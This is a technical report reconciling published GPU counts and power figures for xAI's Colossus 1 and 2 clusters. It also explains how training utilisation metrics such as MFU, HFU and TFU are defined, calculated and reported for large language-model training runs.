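When Anthropic announced its lease of the site in May 2026, it said the site had over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW. Two trade press articles, Converge Digest's *SpaceXAI Taps Colossus 1 for Anthropic* and Wccftech's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its Mish-Mash Of GPUs*, repeat the total and name the same three chip types. Wccftech also puts the number of GB200s at around 30,000.

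Some accounts put the number of GB200s at 20,000. That figure may come from subtracting 200,000 older GPUs from Anthropic's total of "over" 220,000 and ignoring the "over". The site's power requirement doesn't settle which count is right. At SpaceX's rates per chip, the site would need 298 MW with 20,000 GB200s and 317 MW with 30,000. "More than 300 MW" fits the higher count slightly better, but the difference is smaller than the rounding in these numbers. The 30,000 figure is the better one to use because it has a named source.

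Not all of these chips ran all the time. In September 2025, images showed that xAI had removed some of the site's older cooling units while a new substation was still unconnected. Epoch AI estimates that running capacity fell from 340 to 268 MW and recovered by November. It inferred this from the cooling equipment because outsiders can't see which servers are on.

Power figures for Colossus 1 vary as much as the chip counts:

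- 130 MW is the first cluster only.
- "More than 300 MW" is Anthropic's figure for the whole site, presumably for the computers alone.
- 340 MW is Epoch AI's estimate of IT power, which includes the network.
- 500 MW is the supply. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, adds 300 MW from the grid to about 198 MW from twelve gas turbines on the site.

Dividing 500 MW by 1,300 W per H100 would give 385,000 GPUs, far more than anyone has reported. A site's power supply also has to run the cooling, and operators usually want some power in reserve.

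### Colossus 2 from above

Colossus 2 has only Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI matches SpaceX's batches to dates as follows:

| Date of image or estimate | GPUs running | IT power (MW) | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 239 | 0.28 |
| 6 April 2026 | and 110,000 GB300 | 490 | 0.56 |
| 15 June 2026 | and 220,000 GB300 | 946 | 1.11 |

Most of these numbers are calculated from SpaceX's filing, so they don't independently confirm it. Epoch AI gets the IT power by adding its usual 14 per cent to SpaceX's compute power (210 becomes 239, and 830 becomes 946), and the H100-equivalents by multiplying SpaceX's chip counts by 2.53.

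The independent evidence comes from the equipment outside the buildings. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 cooling units, which could support about 200 MW. By June 2026, it estimated that the cooling could handle about 850 MW of IT power and that the gas turbines could supply about 900 MW. These estimates are roughly 5 to 10 per cent below the 946 MW on Epoch AI's own page, but the method is too rough for that gap to mean much.

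The weakest claim is that the last 220,000 GB300s were running by mid-June. On 1 June, SpaceX still described them as a coming expansion. Two weeks later, Epoch AI judged that they were in place because the site had enough cooling and electricity for them, which shows only that the site was ready. It's reasonable to think the chips had arrived, given how much a developer loses by leaving a finished building empty, but the images can't confirm it.

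### Reconciling the totals

Together, the two sites had about 450,000 GPUs running in early April 2026 (230,000 and 220,000) and 670,000 once the next phase was complete. Most published totals differ from these for identifiable reasons.

The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* adds up the filing's four batches and gets about 540,000 GPUs. This total includes 220,000 that SpaceX had only planned when it filed and omits about 130,000 that had been running at Colossus 1 for nearly a year, so the two errors partly cancel out. Another figure, about 325,000, comes from Anthropic's contract, and Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* explains it as the contract's full scope across both sites.

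| Published count | What it covers | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Colossus 1 in September 2024 | First cluster only |
| Over 220,000 | Colossus 1 in May 2026 | 200,000 H100s and H200s plus 20,000 to 30,000 GB200s |
| About 325,000 | Anthropic's contract | All of Colossus 1 and about 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 |
| About 500,000 | The whole fleet, in press accounts | Close to the 450,000 running in April 2026, plus some not yet switched on |
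| 540,000 | The four batches in the filing | Includes planned chips, omits later additions to Colossus 1 |
| 550,000 | The whole fleet in some accounts, Colossus 2 alone in others | Plausible for the fleet in spring 2026, early for Colossus 2 alone |

The most confusing figure is 550,000, which some press accounts give as the number of "H100s and H200s" in the fleet. The total may be about right for spring 2026, but the chip types are wrong. SpaceX lists 220,000 GB200s and GB300s as already online at Colossus 2, and no source with a breakdown puts more than 200,000 H100s and H200s at Colossus 1.

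The mistake roughly halves the estimate of the fleet's computing power. A fleet of 550,000 H100s and H200s counts as 550,000 H100e. A fleet of the 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 320,000 Blackwells would have the same number of chips but count as about 1.09 million H100e. Interpreting xAI's reported utilisation of 11 per cent requires knowing which of these fleets it refers to.

Wccftech and Cleanview get the chip types right but place all 550,000 chips at Colossus 2. That is 110,000 more than the total of the filing's three batches for that site, one of which SpaceX still described as planned.

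### From 560 megawatts to a gigawatt

SpaceX also publishes a power figure for its whole fleet, called Nameplate Compute Draw, which is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their "all-in power draw". It excludes cooling and losses in the power supply. On 31 March 2026 the figure was 1.0 GW.

The three finished clusters in the filing add up to only 560 MW. The later additions to Colossus 1 explain part of the difference. At SpaceX's figures for power per GPU, another 100,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s need about 187 MW, bringing the total to 747 MW. If "all-in" includes the network, the total would be about 14 per cent higher, or 852 MW.

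That leaves roughly 150 to 250 MW, enough for 65,000 to 125,000 GB300s. The most likely explanation is that SpaceX had installed part of the next phase by the end of March but hadn't brought it online. SpaceX counts installed chips whether or not they are running. Or it may have GPUs at other data centres, which it would also count.

The same time lag may have occurred in 2025. SpaceX's total for 30 September 2025 was 0.6 GW, roughly what all of Colossus 1 and the first cluster at Colossus 2 would need together. Epoch AI's first image of that cluster in operation dates from almost three weeks later.

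The 1.0 GW figure is the sum of both sites, and Colossus 2 accounted for about two thirds of it at most. SpaceX claims to have built the first "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but this figure does not show that xAI has ever used a gigawatt of chips for a single training run.

### The newest figures

SpaceX (2026) told investors in August that its total had reached 1.4 GW by the end of June. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports 1.7 GW at the end of September. SpaceX didn't give chip counts with either figure, but the method used for March gives rough estimates. The lower end of each range below assumes that the total includes the network, and the higher end assumes that it doesn't.

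| Date | SpaceX's total (GW) | Implied GPUs at Colossus 2 | Implied GPUs at both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | 1.0 | 285,000–345,000 | 515,000–575,000 |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.4 | 460,000–545,000 | 690,000–775,000 |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.7 | 590,000–695,000 | 820,000–925,000 |

These estimates assume that every new chip was a GB300 at Colossus 2. Rounding in SpaceX's totals could shift each range by another 25,000 or so. The September row is the least certain, because some of the newest chips may be of a different type or at a different site. Still, the table suggests that the figure of 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 was far too high in March and about right by the summer, and that the next phase was larger than the filing's minimum of 220,000 chips.

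Epoch AI's latest estimate for Colossus 2, from 12 August, is still 946 MW. Adding Colossus 1 brings the total to 1.29 GW, about 0.4 GW less than SpaceX's total for the end of September. Epoch AI expects a third building to raise Colossus 2 to 1.53 GW and 1.82 million H100 equivalents by late February 2027.

SpaceX's own plans are much more ambitious. In August it expected to end 2026 with over 2 GW. After the third-quarter results, the broker Hargreaves Lansdown reported in *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* that the company now expected around 3 GW by the end of 2026 and another 10 GW in 2027. To get from 1.7 to 3 GW, SpaceX would have to add 1.3 GW in one quarter, more than four times what it added in the previous one. However, the two figures may not be comparable, because the broker's "data centre capacity" could include cooling, which SpaceX's nameplate total excludes.

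The mix of chips will also change. Musk said in August that SpaceX would build only with NVIDIA hardware from then on, and that he preferred the Vera Rubin generation. Once those chips arrive in large numbers, dividing SpaceX's total power by the 2,000 W of a GB300 will no longer give a reliable chip count.

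## How is utilisation defined and calculated?

Engineers use "utilisation" for at least six different quantities, and one cluster can score 99 per cent on one and 40 per cent on another. In a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100s, the owner has assigned 9,500 to a training run, so 95 per cent of the chips are allocated. While the run is going, monitoring tools show these GPUs as busy 99 per cent of the time. The arithmetic the model requires uses 40 per cent of their peak dense throughput, which is the model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). The chips also repeat some calculations to save memory, so the arithmetic they actually perform uses 50 per cent of that peak. Breakdowns and restarts take up a tenth of the run's time.

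| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out | Hypothetical cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Chips assigned to a job | Whether the chips do any work | 95% |
| "GPU busy" | Time in which any program is running on the chip | How much of the chip the program uses | 99% |
| Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) | Arithmetic the model requires, as a share of peak | Repeated calculations, and the reasons for lost time | 40% |
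| Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) | All arithmetic the chips perform, as a share of peak | Whether the arithmetic advances the training | 50% |
| Tensor Flop Utilization (TFU) | Activity of the chip's matrix circuits, adjusted for clock speed | Whether the arithmetic advances the training | about 51% |
| Effective training time, or goodput | Time in which the run makes progress that it keeps | How fast the run is during that time | 90% |

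The share of the cluster's rated computing power that goes into training the model is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40, or 34 per cent. This share can also be low when MFU is high. If a well-tuned run has an MFU of 50 per cent but uses only 2,000 of the 10,000 chips, and the rest are idle, the owner gets 10 per cent of the cluster's rated computing power.

### Why a busy chip may be doing little

The "GPU utilisation" shown by nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, is the share of time that at least one program is running on the chip. An H100 has 132 processing units called streaming multiprocessors. A program that uses one of them raises the reading as much as a program that uses all 132.

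A program that is waiting for data from another GPU also counts as running. In a synchronous training run, thousands of chips can therefore wait for one straggler while the dashboard shows nearly 100 per cent utilisation.

Communication can take up part of a chip even in normal operation. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China with the same peak speed. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), up to 20 of each chip's streaming multiprocessors, or about 15 per cent, handled network traffic during training. These multiprocessors were busy but did no arithmetic that counts towards MFU.

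### Counting the arithmetic

Google introduced MFU in its 2022 paper on PaLM, a large language model. Most earlier reports had used HFU. NVIDIA (2026) describes MFU as the number of tokens a system processes per second, divided by the number it could process if every chip ran at its peak. That maximum depends on how many FLOPs it takes to train the model on one token.

Most of the answer comes from the model's parameters:

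1. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number that comes from the token and adds the result to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOPs per parameter.
2. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how the loss depends on each parameter, which takes another 2 FLOPs.
3. It also calculates how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs this for its own gradient. This takes 2 more.

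Training therefore takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. The update at the end of each step adds almost nothing, because it happens only once per batch of millions of tokens. In an MoE model, only the active parameters count.

This rule leaves out part of the work. In an operation called attention, the model compares each token with other tokens in the text and combines information from the relevant ones. The chip does this by multiplying numbers computed from the tokens by one another rather than by parameters, so a parameter count misses it. The amount of this computation per token grows with the length of the text.

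Each layer has several attention "heads", which make separate comparisons, and the head dimension is how many numbers a head uses for each token. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) gives the cost of one layer's forward pass as 4 × length² × head dimension × number of heads. Dividing by the length gives the cost per token. Multiplying by three adds the backward pass, and multiplying by the number of layers covers the whole model:

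attention FLOPs per token = 12 × layers × heads × head dimension × text length

MFU is then:

MFU = tokens per second × (6 × active parameters + attention FLOPs per token) ÷ (number of chips × dense peak per chip)

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so they require 6 × 405 billion = 2,430 billion FLOPs per token. The model has 126 layers with 128 heads each and a head dimension of 128, so attention needs another 203 billion FLOPs per token in texts of 8,192 tokens.

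However, a language model predicts each token from the earlier ones only, so about half of these comparisons are unnecessary and good software skips them. Developers disagree about whether to count the skipped half. The PaLM paper counted it, but NVIDIA apparently does not. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of benchmark results, lists a Llama 3.1 405B run at 3,428 TFLOP/s and 1,358 tokens per second per GPU, or 2,524 billion FLOPs per token. This is close to the 2,531 billion that the formula gives with half the attention, compared with 2,633 billion with all of it.

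The choice matters more for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek published both versions for the same run on 2,048 GPUs. The MFU was 43.7 per cent when counting all of the attention computation and 38.9 per cent when counting only the necessary half.

Attention accounts for a larger share of the arithmetic in small models and on long texts. When half the comparisons are counted, it adds 4 per cent to the arithmetic for Llama 3.1 405B at 8,192 tokens and 67 per cent at 131,072. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes training software written with AI, attention accounts for 26.5 per cent of the arithmetic for a model with 130 million parameters.

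The formula also has to change with the model's design. In the Chinese model GLM-5, for example, each token attends to only 2,048 selected tokens, although a smaller component still scores all the earlier ones, according to *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026). The standard formula would greatly overstate such a model's attention arithmetic on long texts.

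### What MFU leaves out

MFU counts only matrix multiplication as useful work. Other work, such as normalising the numbers between layers, involves few operations but a lot of reading and writing in memory. NVIDIA cites a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, in which matrix multiplication made up 99.8 per cent of the FLOPs but only 61 per cent of the running time. Unless the other work had also become faster, the MFU could not have exceeded 61 per cent, even with every multiplication running at the chip's peak speed.

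MFU also doesn't show why time was lost. Slow memory, a slow network or an idle pipeline could all produce the same MFU, so an engineer needs a breakdown of the step time to find out what to fix. In DeepSeek's test, for example, a training step took 19.9 seconds, of which 2.1 seconds were the pipeline's idle time, or "bubble".

### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300

In July 2026, NVIDIA announced a record 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU for training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300 GPUs. The announcement omits tokens per second and MFU, but both can be calculated.

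For DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, the simple rule gives 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion FLOPs per token. Dividing 1,648 trillion by 222 billion gives 7,423 tokens per second per GPU.

That is too high. An August 2026 release in a newer edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* includes an almost identical run, with the same model and number of GB300s. It reached 1,635 TFLOP/s and processed 6,288 tokens per second per GPU, so NVIDIA counts 260 billion FLOPs per token. At that rate, the record run processed about 6,340 tokens per second per GPU, or 1.6 million across all 256 GPUs.

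The missing 38 billion FLOPs have two main sources. DeepSeek's two MFU figures imply that the necessary half of the attention computation takes about 30 billion FLOPs per token. Another 10 billion come from an extra module that trains the model to predict one more token ahead. NVIDIA's older benchmarks, which don't include this module, work out at 250 billion FLOPs per token. The parts add up to slightly more than 260 billion, but the difference is small enough to come from rounding in the 37 billion figure.

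The MFU is the 1,648 TFLOP/s divided by the chip's peak, which depends on the number format. Sparsity doubles the GB300's peak in BF16 and FP8. In FP4, NVIDIA's figures show it raising the peak by only a third, from 1,080 to 1,440 PFLOP/s per rack, or from 15 to 20 PFLOP/s per GPU.

| Number format | Dense peak per GPU (TFLOP/s) | Record as share of dense peak | Record as share of sparse peak |
|---|---|---|---|
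| BF16 | 2,500 | 66% | 33% |
| FP8 | 5,000 | 33% | 16% |
| FP4 | 15,000 | 11% | 8% |

The same run's utilisation therefore ranges from 8 to 66 per cent. The best single figure is 33 per cent. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't name the format, but the almost identical run in August used MXFP8, a type of FP8 in which each small block of numbers has its own scaling factor. The FP4 row would be relevant only if the chips had trained in FP4.

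The table also shows that a utilisation percentage is ambiguous unless the peak is stated. A figure of 33 per cent could be relative to either the dense FP8 peak or the sparse BF16 peak, because both are 5,000 TFLOP/s.

Published comparisons sometimes mix dense and sparse peaks by accident. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists BF16 peaks of 2.25 PFLOP/s for the B200 and 5 PFLOP/s for its successor, the B300, but the first figure is dense and the second is sparse. Comparing them directly makes the B300 look more than twice as fast for BF16 training, when the two chips have nearly the same dense peak.

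### How good is the record?

Most of the speedup that NVIDIA reports from the GB200 to the GB300 comes from software. NVIDIA compares its 1,648 TFLOP/s on the GB300 with 606 TFLOP/s in "earlier" GB200 results, a ratio of 2.7, and describes the difference as roughly a threefold gain in one generation of hardware. In NVIDIA's August benchmarks, the GB200 reached 1,276 TFLOP/s on the same model, so the GB300 was 28 per cent faster. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), published in March, reports a smaller gap, with 1,048 TFLOP/s for the GB200 and 1,233 for the GB300.

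The two chips have the same dense peak in FP8, so their MFU in August was 26 and 33 per cent. NVIDIA also says software alone made the GB300 1.5 times as fast on this model in six months. An MFU figure therefore describes a chip and its software at a particular date, and can become outdated within months.

A real training run would probably be slower than the record. In its earlier MoE benchmarks, NVIDIA forced the model to spread its tokens evenly over the experts. In normal training, some experts get more tokens than others, and the rest of the chips have to wait for those that hold the busiest experts. NVIDIA didn't say in its announcement whether it also forced an even spread for the record, but it very likely did.

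### Which peak to divide by

Many developers divide by the BF16 peak even when they train in FP8. DeepSeek did this for V3, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI training and inference systems, uses the BF16 peak for every run. With a fixed denominator, a faster run on the same chips always gets a higher score, but the score no longer shows how close the chips are to their limit and can exceed 100 per cent. NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 405B run, which used FP4 on GB300s, reached 3,428 TFLOP/s, or 137 per cent of the BF16 peak.

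Dividing by the peak of the format used in the run keeps MFU below 100 per cent, but a faster run can then have a lower MFU. On the GB300, switching Llama 3.1 405B from FP8 to FP4 raised the speed by a third, from 1,024 to 1,358 tokens per second per GPU. MFU fell from 52 to 23 per cent because the FP4 peak is three times the FP8 peak.

No single format's peak is exact for a run that mixes formats. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used open-source AI framework, says that MXFP8 can double the peak speed only for eligible matrix multiplications. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, combine the peaks according to how long each part of the work would take at full speed:

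effective peak = total FLOPs ÷ (FLOPs in each format ÷ peak of that format, added up)

Suppose that 80 per cent of the record run's operations were in FP8 and 20 per cent in BF16. For every 1,000 trillion operations, the FP8 part would need at least 0.16 seconds (800 ÷ 5,000) and the BF16 part 0.08 seconds (200 ÷ 2,500). The effective peak would be 1,000 ÷ 0.24, or 4,167 TFLOP/s, and the MFU would be 40 per cent instead of 33. NVIDIA hasn't published the actual proportions, so the true MFU could be somewhat higher or lower.

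Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA saw the effect of the denominator in a run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The run normally mixed BF16, FP8 and FP4, but the engineers switched to BF16 alone several times to look for bugs. The speed per GPU stayed roughly the same, but the reported MFU rose because the peak in the denominator was lower.

### Repeated calculations

The backward pass uses many intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them during the backward pass. This is called recomputation, rematerialisation or activation checkpointing.

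If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform 8 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6. HFU includes the extra 2 and MFU doesn't, so HFU is a third higher than MFU. A run with an MFU of 36 per cent would have an HFU of 48 per cent.

The PaLM paper proposed MFU because a developer can raise HFU by making the chips repeat more work, even though the model doesn't learn any faster. But this recomputation also frees memory, which may allow a better way of dividing the model among the chips. If that makes the whole run faster, MFU rises too.

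Even specialists confuse MFU with HFU. Pedersen and colleagues describe an image and video generation model with a reported MFU of 26 per cent on 256 GB200s. They found that the software had not counted recomputation, added it, and reported a new "MFU" of 33 per cent. By the PaLM definition, the original 26 per cent was the MFU and 33 per cent was the HFU.

Tests of individual programs can have the same problem. *FlashAttention-3* counts 2.5 times as many operations in the backward pass of attention as in the forward pass, because it includes a recomputed multiplication. The ratio under MFU would be 2, so the paper's TFLOP/s figures for the backward pass are closer to HFU.

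### Measuring utilisation from the chip

MFU is accurate only if the FLOPs per token are counted correctly, and NVIDIA has found large errors in its own counts. Pedersen and colleagues examined a 288-GPU job that reported an MFU of 54 per cent, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet. The model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the software counted the experts' FLOPs as if they received all 2,048. The corrected MFU was 18 per cent.

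To avoid such errors, they developed a measure that uses readings from the GPU and doesn't require any knowledge of the model. They called it Overall FLOP Utilization in May 2026, and NVIDIA now calls it Tensor Flop Utilization (TFU). It relies on the Tensor Cores, the circuits in an NVIDIA GPU that multiply matrices:

TFU = share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are active × current clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed

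For example, if an H100's Tensor Cores are active in half of all cycles and the chip runs at 1,464 MHz instead of its maximum of 1,830 MHz, its TFU is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent.

The dense peak assumes that the chip runs at its maximum clock speed. Each of an H100's 132 streaming multiprocessors can perform 4,096 BF16 operations per cycle, and 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion cycles per second gives 989 TFLOP/s. But GPUs slow down to stay within their power and temperature limits. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large matrices continuously, its clock averaged 1,352 MHz. At that speed, the chip could reach at most 74 per cent of its rated peak, even with its Tensor Cores active in every cycle. The ceiling will differ between chips and workloads, but 100 per cent is not a realistic target for a training run.

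TFU is closer to HFU than to MFU because it counts recomputation. It also counts padding, the extra work created when the chip multiplies matrices in fixed-size blocks and fills incomplete blocks with zeros. For large matrices whose dimensions suit the chip, padding added 2 to 3 per cent to the arithmetic on average.

TFU measures how much of the time the circuits are active, so it doesn't require a separate peak for each format. This makes it convenient for runs that mix formats, but also means it can't show whether a smaller format would be faster. A Tensor Core that is always active in BF16 at full clock speed scores 100 per cent, although it could perform twice as many operations per second in FP8.

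The evidence for TFU's accuracy is good for large jobs and weaker for small ones. In controlled tests with single matrix multiplications, TFU was mostly within two percentage points of the true value after the researchers corrected for padding. Across 608 real training jobs on H100s, average TFU and average reported MFU were almost identical, at 25.0 and 25.1 per cent, but the correlation for individual jobs was only 0.53. It rose to 0.78 when the researchers excluded 82 jobs whose FLOP counts they knew to be wrong. Even then, the two measures differed by more than ten percentage points in a sixth of the jobs.

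The two measures agreed much more closely in the 6,144-GPU run, where their averages for each of the 174 jobs had a correlation of 0.98. That doesn't prove that TFU was more accurate where they disagreed. In the 288-GPU job, TFU was 26 per cent, still seven points above the corrected MFU.

A low TFU can reveal that a training run has a problem, but not what is causing it. A robotics lab at NVIDIA noticed an unexpectedly low TFU in a run on 256 H100s and had to examine a detailed recording of the run to find the cause. Someone had left on a debugging option that made the servers run extra checks through their ordinary processors each time the GPUs exchanged data. The Tensor Cores were idle for most of each step. Removing the option raised TFU 2.5-fold.

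### Steady steps or the whole run

All of these measures also depend on the period over which they are averaged. Developers often report MFU for uninterrupted training steps. That is the right choice for comparing two versions of the software, but it leaves out time spent starting the run, saving its state and recovering from failures.

The hypothetical cluster at the beginning had an MFU of 40 per cent in undisturbed steps and an effective training time of 90 per cent. Its MFU over the whole run would be 36 per cent (0.40 × 0.90), because the chips make no lasting progress in the other tenth of the time. Multiplying the two figures is correct only if the 40 per cent excludes interruptions; otherwise it counts the same loss twice.

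*CCL-Bench 1.0* leaves out even more time when it measures Google's TPUs. It divides the model's FLOPs by the time in which the operations that perform them are running, so time a chip spends only waiting for the network isn't counted. The score can be high even if the chips spend much of each step waiting, so it isn't comparable with an MFU calculated from tokens per second.

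## What utilisation do large training runs reach?

Developers have reported MFUs of roughly 20 to 45 per cent for large training runs. Meta reached 38 to 43 per cent on H100s when it trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. In 2026, Reflection reached only 21 per cent on the much newer GB300s when it trained Beam. Engineers can exceed 50 per cent in benchmarks, but those runs are short and usually use fewer chips.

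The table lists figures from real training, taken from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), DeepSeek's account of training V3, and *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes Turkish models for legal text. Every percentage is relative to the dense BF16 peak, even though DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8.

| Published | Model and stage | Chips | Number format | MFU | Averaged over |
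|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 H100 | BF16 | 43% | Not stated |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 41% | Not stated |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, long texts | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 38% | Not stated |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | FP8 and BF16 | 39–44%, depending on how attention is counted | Training steps |
| 2026 | Mecellem, 1.7 billion parameters | up to 400 H100 | BF16 | 20–21% | Median, without saving and validation |
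| 2026 | Mecellem, 4 billion parameters | H100 | BF16 | 19% | Median |
| 2026 | Beam, main training | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 21% | Steady operation |
| 2026 | Beam, main training | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 18% | All executed steps, including warm-up after restarts |
| 2026 | Beam, 32,000-token texts | GB300 | BF16 | 13.7% | Median |
| 2026 | Beam, 512,000-token texts | GB300 | BF16 | 7.7% | Median |

Reflection calculated its MFU differently from the others. It left out attention and divided by 2,250 TFLOP/s, the BF16 peak of a variant called the B300 Max-Q. Beam's MFU falls from 21 per cent to 19 per cent if we use the standard GB300's peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s and include attention, which would add 2 per cent to the arithmetic.

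Leaving out attention lowers the calculated MFU much more for long texts. In the last two stages, Beam's chips did a lot of attention work that Reflection didn't count, so their MFU was higher than 13.7 and 7.7 per cent. How much higher depends on the lengths of the documents, because tokens attend only to others in the same document. For Llama 3.1 405B, attention can increase the arithmetic by as much as 67 per cent at 131,072 tokens. If Meta counted all of that, its 38 per cent would be about 23 per cent by Reflection's method.

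An MFU of around 40 per cent is a common target but not a typical result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends more than 40 per cent. Lambda's *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques*, a marketing page from a company that rents out GPUs, puts most large-scale training at 35 to 45 per cent and claims over 60 per cent for its own tuned benchmarks. But the 608 H100 jobs that NVIDIA examined in its own fleet averaged 25 per cent, and the Mecellem models had an even lower MFU. Small jobs get less tuning, and small models use the chip less efficiently because their matrices are smaller.

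### Why Llama's MFU fell from 43 to 41 per cent

Meta spread each copy of Llama 3.1 405B over 128 GPUs. It divided the layers among 16 pipeline stages and split each stage's matrices across the eight GPUs of one server. It could run 64 copies on 8,192 GPUs and 128 copies on 16,384. A training step covered 2,048 texts of 8,192 tokens in both cases, so doubling the cluster halved the texts per copy from 32 to 16.

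Meta blames this smaller batch per copy for the drop in MFU. A small batch is a problem because the pipeline has to fill and empty in every step. Suppose a pipeline has p stages, the software cuts the batch into m portions, and each portion spends one unit of time in each stage. The last stage has to wait p − 1 units for the first portion, and the whole pass takes m + p − 1 units. Each stage works for m of them, so:

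idle fraction = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 16 stages and 16 portions, the GPUs would be idle for 15 ÷ 31, or 48 per cent of the time.

Meta avoided most of this loss by interleaving the layers. Each stage holds about eight single layers from different parts of the model instead of eight consecutive ones. A portion then spends an eighth as long on each visit to a stage, so the pipeline fills eight times as fast. The idle fraction falls to 15 ÷ (8 × 16 + 15), or 10 per cent, with 16 texts per copy, and to 15 ÷ (8 × 32 + 15), or 6 per cent, with 32.

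Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, report similar values from Meta's training system. Idle time was 12 per cent of computing time with 16 texts per copy and 5 per cent with 32. (The first figure is 12 and not 10 partly because they divide by computing time, not by the total.)

The extra idle time accounts for nearly all of the difference in speed per GPU between Meta's two clusters. GPUs in the smaller cluster averaged 430 TFLOP/s each. If idle time rose from 5 to 12 per cent of computing time and nothing else changed, that speed would fall to 430 × 1.05 ÷ 1.12, or 403 TFLOP/s, close to the 400 TFLOP/s Meta measured in the larger cluster.

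With the same layout on 100,000 GPUs, Meta would have about 780 copies of the model, each with fewer than three texts per batch, and the GPUs would be idle about 40 per cent of the time. A developer with that many GPUs needs a larger batch or a different layout. Beyond a certain batch size, however, the model learns less from each additional token.

The stages also have to take equally long, or the slowest one holds up the rest. The first stage of a language model also converts tokens into lists of numbers, and the last also computes the predictions and the loss. Meta therefore removed one layer from each end, which is why the model has 126 layers instead of 128. In a scaled-down test, this made training 6.5 per cent faster. It also freed enough memory that the GPUs no longer had to recompute intermediate results. Training was 17.5 per cent faster than with an unbalanced pipeline that needed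 recomputation.

### Why long texts lowered it to 38 per cent

In a later stage, Meta lengthened the texts to 131,072 tokens but kept the number of tokens per step the same, so each step contained only 128 texts. With 128 copies of the model, each copy would have received one text per step, and its GPUs would have been idle about two thirds of the time.

Meta instead used context parallelism, which split each text across 16 groups of GPUs. Only eight sets of GPUs then shared the 128 texts, so each set again had 16 texts for its pipeline.

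When a text is split across GPUs, they have to exchange data in every layer, because attention compares tokens in different parts of the text. In long-context jobs on about 8,000 GPUs, Chu and colleagues found that this exchange held up the GPUs for 7.6 per cent of the time. The network caused a third of the delay, and the rest was spent waiting for the slowest GPU in each group. The work is uneven because a training text usually contains several documents, and a GPU that gets part of a long document has more comparisons to make. The slowest GPU spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest.

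In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) blame the fall to 38 per cent on the communication needed for "ring attention", in which GPUs pass data around a ring while they compute. That is probably wrong, because Meta instead had each GPU collect all the data it needed before computing. Meta calculated that overlapping the transfers with computation would have made training at most 2.6 per cent faster.

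The 38 per cent figure also appears in other papers without the caveat that it applies only to the long-context stage. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives it as the MFU of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs. Most of the training used shorter texts and ran at 41 per cent or more.

### Exchanging data between chips

Averaging the gradients adds little time if the chips can do it while they compute. Meta overlapped all of this network traffic with other work except the first and last transfers of each step.

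A SemiAnalysis benchmark by Patel and Nishball measures the remaining overhead for Llama 3 70B on 64 to 2,048 H100s. Only the number of model copies grew, while the layout and the batch per copy stayed the same, so the extra overhead should come mainly from exchanging gradients among more GPUs.

| Number format | MFU on 64 H100s | MFU on 2,048 H100s | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, against the BF16 peak | 54.5% | 53.7% | 1.5% |
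| FP8, against the FP8 peak | 38.1% | 35.5% | 7% |

Patel and Nishball put the FP8 loss at 10 per cent, but their MFU figures imply 7 per cent. The loss is larger in FP8, probably because the chips finish their arithmetic sooner, so less of the data exchange can take place during it. FP8 was about a third faster than BF16 on 2,048 GPUs, despite its lower MFU.

The exchange is harder to overlap with computation when each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters and has to fetch the rest over the network for every layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb of 10 to 15 per cent overhead for this method on 64 GPUs. Meta considered using it without a pipeline. Chu and colleagues calculated that each GPU would have performed 8,192 operations per byte of parameters it fetched, but an H100 can perform about 19,800 in the time its network connection takes to deliver one byte.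 The GPUs would have spent more than half of the forward pass waiting.

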